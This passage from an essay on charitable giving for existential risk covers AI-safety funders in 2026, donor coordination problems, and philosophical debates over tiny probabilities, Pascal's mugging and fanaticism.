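Cook's discount makes the reversal easier. If the foundation spends only 55 per cent of the freed money in time, the gift to the middling-odds project achieves 1 + (0.9 × 0.55 × 2), or about 2, instead of 2.8. The long shot is now the better gift once f passes 0.79.

His model holds the foundation's strategy fixed, but the strategy has since changed. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, raised its 2026 budget for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which it called a "one-off surge". Faster spending makes freed money less likely to go to waste.

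In AI safety, the foundation has had more trouble finding staff than finding money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, an account from inside Coefficient Giving, explains that each grantmaker the organisation could have hired but didn't usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. A $5,000 gift that frees $5,000 for such a funder adds to money it already has in abundance. The gift would help more if it saved the staff an investigation, but few gifts of that size do.

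### Who is paying in 2026

Among funders that publish their figures, Coefficient Giving is the largest in the field by a wide margin. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. However, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2026), reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed across all its causes in 2025. In September 2026, Coefficient announced in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety alone that year, including $352 million in August. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

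The other funders are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Founders Pledge runs a catastrophic-risk programme with money from its members. The Hewlett Foundation (2026), a large general-purpose American foundation, has announced a $100 million initiative on emerging technology and security. That subject is wider than existential risk. EA Funds has replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund.

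| Funder | Money | Limits on what it funds |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Turns down many good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025, over $150 million so far in 2026 | As above |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20–40 million expected in 2026 | Tallinn sets the priorities |
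| Hewlett Foundation | $100 million initiative, with $20 million of exploratory grants made or planned in 2026 | Emerging technology and security |
| Founders Pledge, catastrophic risks | $10.8 million received in 2025 | 15 grantees in 2025 |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | About $1 million to start | Grants usually under $150,000; no nuclear or biosecurity work unless it involves AI |

EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that people who have grown rich from AI could intend to give an extra $37 billion to $100 billion a year, with much of the early money going to AI risks. Even the bottom of that range is about 37 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. Coefficient Giving is preparing for an influx of money, though it says it is unclear how much will arrive, or when. If the money does arrive, f should rise for every project that the new donors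 can easily find, and r′ should fall as they fund projects further down the list.

Today f is probably highest for well-known AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of untrustworthy AI, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Coefficient Giving tells grantees like these to think about how they could spend more. A $5,000 gift to one of them may well increase its budget for now, because the size of the grant is already settled. But when the grant comes up for renewal, Coefficient Giving will look at the organisation's reserves.

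Other funders are less likely to pay for small or awkward projects. The outgoing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that many of the grants he was keenest on were hard for an institution to make. They went to individuals or companies, or to work close to politics, and carried legal or reputational risks. EA Funds says that a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens, and that many institutions don't make grants that small.

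Work on nuclear risk probably also has few other funders who would step in if a donor didn't give. Founders Pledge describes itself as one of the largest funders of unofficial diplomacy on catastrophic risks, including talks on nuclear stability between Americans, Chinese and Russians. Yet its entire catastrophic-risk programme took in less in 2025 than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety on an average day in August 2026.

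A low f doesn't indicate whether a project's odds are long. A new AI safety group with a $25,000 budget belongs to the same middling-odds field as Redwood, so a donor who worries about replacement can look for neglected work there before considering asteroid projects. She should also ask why the work is neglected. If several funders have examined a project and think it useless or harmful, f will be zero, but r may be zero or negative.

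### Waiting for someone else to pay

Donors who consider whether someone else would pay anyway can make one another worse off. In December 2014, GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* described two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each fill a charity's whole funding gap if the other didn't. If either learns that the other plans to pay, they will keep their money for something else, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait.

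For example, suppose Alice and Bob each have $1,000, and their shared favourite can use only $1,000 in total. Alice thinks a dollar does 10 units of good there, 4 at her own second choice and 1 at Bob's second choice. Bob's views mirror hers.

| What happens | Good done, in thousands of units, by Alice's values | By Bob's values |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays for the favourite and Alice funds her second choice | 14 | 11 |
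| Alice pays for the favourite and Bob funds his second choice | 11 | 14 |
| Each pays half and gives the rest to a second choice | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Both pay in full, and half the money sits idle | 10 | 10 |
| Both wait, then fund their second choices | 5 | 5 |

If p is the chance that Bob pays, Alice expects 11 − p from paying and 5 + 9p from holding back. These are equal when p is 0.6, so she holds back whenever she is more than 60 per cent sure he will pay. If neither can find out what the other will do, the only stable pattern in which both follow the same strategy is for each to pay 60 per cent of the time. Then 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4) both hold back, and the charity they both like best gets nothing. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* warns of this outcome. On average each of them gets 10.4, below the 12.5 they would get by splitting the cost.

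Michelle Hutchinson pointed out in a comment on GiveWell's post that the conflict between Alice and Bob depends on their having different second choices. If they shared their information and agreed on a second choice, neither would mind who paid for the favourite.

In a real case that year, GiveWell thought a deworming charity should raise at most $6.3 million, while a donor who planned to give $1 million wanted the charity to have up to $8.3 million. If GiveWell had acted on the donor's plan, it would have steered other people's money away and kept the total at about $6.3 million, making f equal to 1. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, the total would have reached $7.3 million and f would have been zero. They settled on $6.8 million, so half the gift was replaced. GiveWell considered this fair to both sides and wanted donors to keep telling it their plans.

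GiveWell chose to have Good Ventures, a foundation, announce its grants before the December giving season. If the foundation had waited and topped each charity up to a target, an individual's choice of charity would have made almost no difference.

Committing to a fixed share of the gap has a similar aim, but it works less well if unmet needs carry over to the next year. Suppose a foundation pays half of whatever gap remains each year. A dollar given today makes next year's gap a dollar smaller, so the foundation gives 50 cents less that year, 25 cents less the year after, and 12.5 cents less the year after that. Those cuts add up to 87.5 per cent of the gift, the share at which the long shot became as good as the alternative in the reversal example. Splitting the gap this way protects a donor best when the need is new and will expire within the year.

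A matching offer works in the opposite direction. Open Philanthropy once offered to add two dollars for every dollar given to the Long-Term Future Fund, up to $3.5 million, and donors had used up the offer by December 2023, according to a comment on an EA Funds update. While such an offer is open, f is −2, provided that the foundation would not have given the money anyway. With one-to-one matching, f is −1. In *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali*, Karnofsky (2016) and the economist discussed these arrangements, including a combination of splitting and some replacement. A matching funder gives up control of how much each charity gets, since that depends on other people's gifts.

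Publishing funding gaps helps with a simpler problem, that donors don't know what others have left unfunded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists work that its advisers recommended beyond the $34.92 million Tallinn was expected to give. A donor who picks from that list can be fairly sure that she isn't replacing Tallinn's money, at least in that round, but she may be replacing money from another reader of the list. In 2014, GiveWell decided against frequent updates on how much each charity had raised because it worried that donors would use them to offset one another's gifts. It promised a notice only when a charity was sure to reach its maximum.

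Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, automatically splits a project's cost among the funders who want it, in proportion to how much each is giving away. If one funder has $15 million in the round and another has $5 million, they pay $75,000 and $25,000 towards a $100,000 project they both want. Neither gains by waiting for the other. The smaller funder's money still replaces a quarter of what the larger one would otherwise pay, but both can see this. The platform expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, with Tallinn and Moskovitz among the funders.

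Pooled funds save donors the work of finding neglected projects. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000, and few donors could have found or checked so many by themselves. But a fund depends on the people who run it. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, which had taken money from more than 2,000 donors, is closing as well. Both had received money from Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) reports that Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements and found only one that was available and ready for evaluation. Some or all of the money the fund receives from October 2026 will therefore wait until Giving What We Can has evaluated more of them in early 2027. Checking first is defensible, but the money will come too late for a small project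 that runs out of funding this winter.

A donor lottery is another way to share the work of research. A hundred people put in $5,000 each, and one of them, drawn at random, decides where the $500,000 goes. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of directing a hundred times her own gift, so on average she still directs $5,000. If investigating the options properly takes 40 hours, the group spends 40 hours on it instead of 4,000. The winner can also fund a whole new project that no single member could have started. A foundation can still withdraw once she has paid, so she should ask about its plans first, although the foundation, like Alice, has some reason not to tell her.

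## If only tiny odds remained, should a donor still give?

Yudkowsky's objection to tiny-odds giving assumes that the donor has something better to fund. He made that assumption harder to hold in a 2022 post, which argued that nobody was going to make advanced AI safe in time, so humanity would almost certainly die, and that people should work for a more dignified death. He published it as an April Fool's joke, but a commenter who had cleared his answer with Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he knew, only the title and one reply at the end were jokes.

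### Counting in log odds

Yudkowsky proposed measuring dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 1, and a 0.1 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 999. On a logarithmic scale every doubling of the odds counts the same, as one bit. Two projects can therefore earn one bit each and do very different amounts of good:

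- Doubling odds of 1 to 1 gives 2 to 1, which raises the chance of survival from 50 to 67 per cent.
- Doubling odds of 1 to 999 gives 2 to 999, which raises it from 0.1 to about 0.2 per cent.

The first project adds 167 times as much probability as the second. The scale does help explain why anyone would start from such a low chance. Ten doublings of the odds raise a 0.1 per cent chance to slightly over 50 per cent, and the tenth adds nearly 17 percentage points, but only if others have already supplied the first nine. Yudkowsky warned readers not to get their hopes up about that.

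If a donor knows the chance of survival, measuring in bits or in percentage points ranks any two projects in the same order. The rankings can differ when she is unsure of that chance. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that it is 0.1 per cent and thinks there is a 10 per cent probability that it is 50 per cent. One project would double the odds of survival only if the chance is 0.1 per cent, and another only if it is 50 per cent. On average, the first adds 0.9 bits and 0.09 percentage points, while the second adds 0.1 bits and 1.7 percentage points. A donor who wants humanity to survive should pick the second.

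Yudkowsky would be suspicious of her hopeful case. He wrote that people who say "we're dead anyway unless this works, so assume it works" rarely do it only once, and they don't keep count. Someone who makes three convenient assumptions, each with a 10 per cent chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. The commenter who had consulted him described the talk of dignity as a way to pursue survival while guarding against such wishful thinking. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted the log-odds goal for the sake of argument but called the framing depressing. In card games, "outs" are the draws that could still win the game.

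### Did the 2013 rule now tell people to stop?

Readers remembered that Yudkowsky had renounced multiplying tiny probabilities by large payoffs. They asked whether work on AI was now the kind of long shot he had told people to avoid, if humanity's chance of survival was close to zero even with everyone's efforts included.

One of his defenders asked a critic how low the chance of survival would have to be before humanity should stop trying. The critic proposed a cutoff based on how often you would expect to see something that unlikely. In personal decisions, he would ignore a chance if the answer was less than once in a lifetime, and in altruistic decisions, if it was less than once in human history. For something on the scale of AI safety, he put the cutoff at about 1 in 1,000, and he offered to withdraw his objection if the chance of success was still above 1 per cent. One of his reasons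 was that people overestimate small chances once somebody draws attention to them.

The defender answered that the 2013 rule was for choosing between projects, such as working on bioterrorism instead of supervolcanoes, and not for deciding whether to give up. He thought 1 in 100 was obviously too high a chance to give up on. He also agreed that some chances are too small to work for, since nobody should work hard to raise humanity's chance from 1 in 10^(10^100) to five times that. His reading fits Yudkowsky's 2013 concession that tiny chances of protecting the far future still outrank work that does nothing for it.

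Turning to threats that humanity has a better chance of stopping, as another reader suggested, could achieve far less per dollar than work on AI if AI left only a 0.1 per cent chance of survival. A future saved from an asteroid would still be 99.9 per cent likely to be lost, so the $1 billion asteroid programme's increase in the chance of survival would fall from 10^-15 to 10^-18 per dollar. A $10 billion AI programme that doubled the chance of survival would add about 0.1 percentage points, or 10^-13 per dollar, which is a hundred thousand times as much.

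In expectation, that AI programme would also save 8 million people alive today, at $1,250 per life, compared with $5,000 per life for mosquito nets. So a donor can reasonably give at the critic's figure of 1 in 1,000 without counting future generations, provided the programme would double the odds.

For a harder case, suppose the best remaining programme costs $10 billion and has a 1 in 1 billion chance of preventing extinction. In expectation, it saves eight present lives, while the same money spent on nets saves 2 million. If we include Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, the programme saves 10 million in expectation, five times as many as the nets. Since no other programme offers better odds, the donor can no longer avoid the argument from tiny probabilities by looking for one.

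### Ignoring small probabilities

She could treat every probability below some threshold as zero, an approach called probability discounting. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview with the philosopher Petra Kosonen, lists several thresholds. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable men of that age ignore it. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, and thinks that people may reasonably choose different numbers. She should ignore the one-in-a-billion programme if she adopts Buffon's threshold, but count it if she adopts Monton's.

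Monton, like the commenter who answered Wiblin, objected that relying on expected value requires many repetitions, and that nobody lives long enough for a tiny chance to come up. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, replies that countless people's decisions provide those repetitions, so even very unlikely bets eventually succeed if everyone takes them.

This reply works better for cheap projects than for expensive ones. A commenter on the EA Forum imagined $70 billion of spending over twenty years, enough for ten million grants of $7,000. If each grant has an independent 1 in 10 million chance of saving humanity, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. At 1 in a trillion each, that chance falls to 1 in 100,000, and he would be much more sceptical. The one-in-a-billion programme does far worse, because humanity would have to fund a billion programmes like it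 to expect one success, at a cost of $10^19, or tens of thousands of years of the world's economic output.

The simplest kind of discounting ignores any outcome whose probability is below a threshold, so its result depends on how finely the donor divides up the outcomes. Toby Ord puts the existential risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over the next hundred years. Kosonen points out that the risk of such a pandemic between 1 and 2 p.m. on 4 January 2055 may be tiny. If Ord's risk is the same in every hour, it is about 1 in 26 million per hour, so a donor with a threshold of one in a million could ignore the risk in each hour, and therefore in the whole century. Under this rule, a free ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a life is also worth no more than no ticket.

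Kosonen describes repairs, but each has a defect. A donor can ignore unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes, but she may then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. She can also rank the outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the two ends of the ranking. That solves the problem of the hours, since extinction is rarely the worst thing that could happen, but a trader could get her to pay for something she could have kept for free.

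One reader of the interview still found it plausible to discount tiny probabilities, because as a child they had believed that accidentally breaking an atom would cause a nuclear explosion. If they hadn't discounted that risk, they would have put a lot of effort into not moving. Discounting was a good rule there because the child had no basis for the probability, which is a different problem from the probability being small.

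### Judging choices together

Wiblin's puzzle about one person and a group of a hundred, in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, applies even to well-founded probabilities. Suppose people must ignore any chance below one in a million. Someone with a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a catastrophe must then refuse to try. But if 100 such people act together and their chances add up, they have a 1 in 100,000 chance and must try, even though each of them does the same thing, at the same cost, as the person who had to refuse.

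Kosonen gives a version in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and many defence systems could try to hit it, each with a tiny chance of success. If 20 million systems launch and each has a 1 in 10 million chance, the chance that at least one hits is about 86 per cent. But if every operator ignores chances below one in a million and launching costs anything, none of them will launch and the asteroid will hit Earth.

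The usual reply is to judge related choices together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* takes this approach to a series of offers, and Pruss (2022) recommends ignoring unlikely outcomes when choosing a policy rather than when making each decision. A million one-in-a-million chances give a 63 per cent chance of at least one win, so someone who turns them all down has probably missed one. Considering the offers together would let them see this and accept.

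The problem with this reply is that somebody has to decide which choices belong together. Suppose there are 999 independent projects, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Together they fall just short of one in a million, so a donor who ignores chances below one in a million should fund none of them. If someone starts a thousandth project, she should fund them all, although nothing about the first 999 has changed. Her reason for giving then depends on what strangers do, and she may not know they exist.

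Judging gifts together also makes discounting tiny probabilities a much weaker objection to existential-risk giving. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) concludes that discounting doesn't undermine the case for putting the far future first. Effective altruists as a group can plausibly make more than a negligible difference to existential risk, so if they judge their gifts together, they have no reason to ignore the effect. If gifts can't be judged together, discounting looks like a bad rule, because each donor would decline to help stop an approaching asteroid and it would hit.

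None of this supports giving to the one-in-a-billion programme, because every gift to it relies on the same improbable success. Judged together, the gifts still have only a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding. Here discounting by groups is consistent with Yudkowsky's clarification that his rule applies to whole projects, not to each donor's share.

### A ceiling on value

Another way to stop the mugger is to put an upper limit on how good any outcome can be. Suppose that the value of N lives is:

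N ÷ (N + 10 billion)

Suppose ten billion lives are worth 0.5 and no number of lives is worth more than 1. If a mugger has a 1 in 10^18 chance of keeping his promise, the expected value of his offer can't exceed 10^-18, however many people he promises to save. Saving one life for certain is worth about 10^-10, which is far more, so the donor keeps her wallet.

This formula is harder to accept when very large goods are nearly certain. It values a trillion lives at 0.9901 and 10^16 lives at 0.999999, so the donor should choose a trillion lives for certain over a 99 per cent chance of ten thousand times as many. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, doubt that the value of most goods levels off like this. They are even more sceptical of a limit on badness, since another year of misery seems no less bad because many came before it.

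The donor must also choose where to set the ceiling, which is as arbitrary as picking a probability threshold. With the formula above, nets beat the one-in-a-billion programme by a factor of about 200,000. If she replaces the formula's 10 billion with 10^16, the programme beats nets by a factor of 2.5.

Wilkinson adapts an older argument from population ethics, the Egyptology objection, to theories of this kind. Suppose a donor must choose between 10 billion lives for certain and a 40 per cent chance of 100 billion. If nobody else has ever lived, the certain option is worth 0.5 and the gamble 0.36. If 100 billion people have already lived, the total is nearer the ceiling, so both options add less. The certain option adds 0.008 and the gamble 0.017, so the donor should gamble. Finding out that far more people lived in ancient Egypt could therefore change what the donor ought to do today, even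 though neither option affects those people.

She could apply the ceiling only to the lives that each decision affects. But then saving 10 billion people in each of two decisions would be worth 1 in total, while saving all 20 billion in one decision would be worth only 0.67. Wilkinson (2023), in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, defends the objection against criticism from the philosophers Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

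### A penalty for claims of influence

The donor could instead return to the repair for Pascal's mugging that gives a claim a lower probability the more people's fates would depend on her if it were true. *Pascal's Muggle* discusses a reason for this penalty suggested by the economist Robin Hanson. In any large population, very few people can be in a position to decide what happens to everyone else. So before looking at any evidence, a person should put her chance of deciding the fate of X people at roughly 1 in X.

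If the evidence is L times likelier when the claim is true than when it is false, and the claim remains improbable, the expected number of lives is:

X × (1 ÷ X) × L = L

X cancels, so only the evidence matters. But if the mugger offers no evidence, L is 1, and paying him five dollars still saves one life in expectation, which is a bargain. Yudkowsky therefore combined this penalty with the one for complicated hypotheses. He could think of no better starting point, although he found the resulting state of mind odd.

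The penalty can have very odd consequences, as the story of the giant apparition shows. When the mugger offers to save a googolplex of people, his victim would need about a googol bits of evidence to overcome the penalty. Nothing she saw could supply that much, because it would always be more likely that her neurons had rearranged themselves by chance to create the illusion. She would also have to reject the physicist's discovery about dark energy, however well it fitted the telescope data.

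Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote a series of posts on tiny probabilities, uses a similar story to argue against such extreme doubt. Suppose the mugger pulls you through a portal and you spend days helping him save the people he described. If you would eventually believe him, your initial probability can't have been nearly as small as his numbers are large.

One defender of the penalty compares it to Occam's razor, which people also accept without proof because they can't learn anything without an assumption of that kind. A critic might answer that Occam's razor helps us predict what we will see, while the penalty seems designed to protect our money.

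The penalty is mild for Bostrom's 10^16 lives, and 53 bits of evidence are enough to overcome it. If the one-in-a-billion estimate already takes the evidence into account, the penalty gives the donor no further reason to reject the programme.

### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

These difficulties lead some philosophers to accept fanaticism, the view that for any sure good, some tiny chance of a large enough good is better. In Wilkinson's example, $2,000 could either buy bed nets that save one life for certain or pay for research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10^100 chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the nets are better, but distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict when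 a fingerprint match had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong as when it had a 1 in a million chance.

His first argument starts with a certain rescue and makes it slightly less certain, over and over:

1. Saving one life for certain is good.
2. A 99.9999 per cent chance of saving 10^10 lives is better.
3. Lowering the chance by the same proportion again, and raising the number of lives to 10^(10^10), is better still.
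4. After about 21 million such steps, the chance is below one in a billion. If every step was an improvement, the last gamble is better than the certain rescue.

The same steps can continue past one in a billion to any probability above zero. Wilkinson admits that someone might deny that every step is an improvement rather than accept the conclusion.

So he offers a second argument, a dilemma for anyone who denies fanaticism. Suppose a donor says that no number of lives, at odds of one in a billion, is better than saving 1,000 for certain. Would some number at those odds be better than saving one life for certain? If she says yes, her ranking changes when the number of lives on both sides is multiplied by a thousand. A ceiling on value leads to this. If she says no, and gives the same answer for every smaller good, there must be a point between one in a billion and certainty where a minute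 change in probability matters more than any number of lives. With a threshold of one in a million, for example, she would prefer a chance just over it of curing one headache to a chance just under it of saving everyone who will ever live, even though nobody can measure probabilities that precisely.

Accepting fanaticism wouldn't necessarily lead the donor to fund the one-in-a-billion programme. Another writer suggested that a fanatic should fund quantum physics instead. On some versions of one theory, certain quantum events split the universe in two and might double all the value in it. He gave this a one-in-a-quintillion chance of being right. If someone could trigger a thousand extra doublings, the value would grow by a factor of about 10^301, so even at those odds any ordinary charity would be negligible by comparison. A commenter replied that if such possibilities exist, an advanced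 and stable civilisation is far more likely to realise them than we are, so a fanatic should help humanity survive. That would lead the donor back to existential risk, unless someone can think of a stranger possibility that doesn't depend on civilisation surviving.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas tell a story in which God gives you, on your deathbed, a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9 per cent chance of giving you ten years and otherwise nothing. He keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years with a 0.999^50,000 chance of working, which is less than 1 in 10^21, and you die that night.

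They show that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must do one of three things:

- A reckless theory lets the devil go all the way, because there is always a payoff large enough to justify the worse odds.
- A timid theory has you refuse some swap, even though it would greatly increase the payoff and barely reduce the chance.
- A non-transitive theory allows each ticket to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

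Recklessness is almost the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism. A ceiling on value or a probability threshold makes a theory timid, but a threshold alone may give little protection. Suppose someone can repeatedly swap her ticket for one that is ten times as good but 0.1 per cent less likely to work. If she uses Buffon's threshold and otherwise maximises expected years of life, she would accept 9,205 swaps before refusing, leaving her with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of living past tonight. With Monton's threshold, she would accept 35,214. She can stop much earlier if she judges the series as a whole, but she then has to turn down a ticket that is ten times as good and only slightly less likely to work.

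A donor who can't decide between the theories might weigh them by how plausible she finds each. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if she does this by maximising expected value, any confidence in recklessness will make her reckless. If she gives it a 1 per cent chance of being right, a payoff a hundred times larger makes up for her doubt, and the devil can always offer one. She could avoid this by instead dividing her money in proportion to her confidence, giving $50 of her $5,000 to the long shot and the rest to nets.

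*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) responds to the paradox by arguing that the donor doesn't need a theory for such cases. It describes decision theory as a tool that stops working when values are huge, and says people can put it aside without being irrational, as they have for most of history. This lets the donor refuse the devil, but it helps her less with the one-in-a-billion programme, because she would need to know whether 10^16 lives is already large enough for the tool to stop working.

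Recent work hasn't removed the problem. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes, to compare options that ordinary arithmetic can't rank. It acknowledges that on many such theories a tiny chance of an infinite good still beats every finite good. Because large finite payoffs cause similar trouble, the paper leaves open whether the solution lies in how we treat infinity. *Eigenism* (2026) objects instead to impartially adding up trillions of future lives, which it says alienates people from the present. A donor who gives distant lives less weight may choose nets over the one-in-a-billion programme, but her reason concerns whose lives count. She would face the devil's tickets again if the payoff went to people she cares about.

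### The mugger who has read Bostrom

Kokotajlo compares the mugger's pitch with a fundraiser's. The mugger says he needs five dollars to save 10^(10^(10^10)) lives in another dimension, and that the chance he is telling the truth must be better than 1 in that number. The fundraiser wants five dollars to help prevent extinction. She admits that a gift is very unlikely to make the difference, but says that with 10^40 lives at stake, it needs only a chance above 1 in 10^40 to save more than one life on average. If we refuse the mugger, should we also refuse the fundraiser?

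Kokotajlo thinks it would be naive to treat the theory as settled and prioritise existential risk above everything else even at odds of one in a quadrillion, and also naive to dismiss everyone who works on it as a victim of Pascal's mugging. He finds it hard to formulate a rule that excludes the mainstream projects without also excluding seat belts and safer nuclear reactors. That argument supports projects whose odds of success are similar to a seat belt's odds of saving a life. The one-in-a-billion programme is harder to defend this way, because seat belts save many lives every year and the programme will almost certainly save none.

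Balfour, in *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, combines the two characters. His mugger meets a descendant of Pascal in a pub and asks for a pint of beer. A secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone, he says, and the brewery also makes vaccines but needs another £2 to keep the electricity on. Pascal gives the plague a one-in-a-billion chance of being real and the brewery story a one-in-a-million chance of being true if it is. The mugger shows him Bostrom's estimate of future lives and multiplies:

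10^-9 × 10^-6 × 10^16 = 10 lives

Pascal objects that humanity would probably die out later anyway, and puts the chance at 99 per cent. That still leaves a tenth of a life in expectation. At 20,000 days to a life, the pint buys 2,000 days (Balfour's mugger mistakenly says two hundred), so Pascal pays.

The mugger then warns Pascal that concern for the future will keep dictating his choices, even about where to shop. Driving to one shop might take him past an embassy, where he could crash into a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal invents an equally far-fetched danger for the other shop and suggests that the two cancel out. The mugger replies that they are unlikely to cancel exactly, and that even the smallest difference would determine which shop he must choose.

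A commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued, much as Karnofsky did about the side effects of saving a life, that if one option gets credit for far-fetched effects on the future, every option should. This would help Pascal, who could ask what else £2 might do for humanity's survival and would probably find a better use for it than buying beer.

While the middling-odds programme is available, Yudkowsky's objection is enough to refuse the mugger, because the programme reduces the risk by 10^-12 per dollar and the pint reduces it by only 5 × 10^-16 per pound. But the one-in-a-billion programme reduces it by only 10^-19 per dollar. If that were the best work left, the pint would be thousands of times better value on Pascal's figures. A donor could still choose the programme because its odds came from evidence and Pascal made his up. If she has no such evidence and funds the programme only because the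 future is so large, then by the same reasoning she should buy the mugger his pint first.
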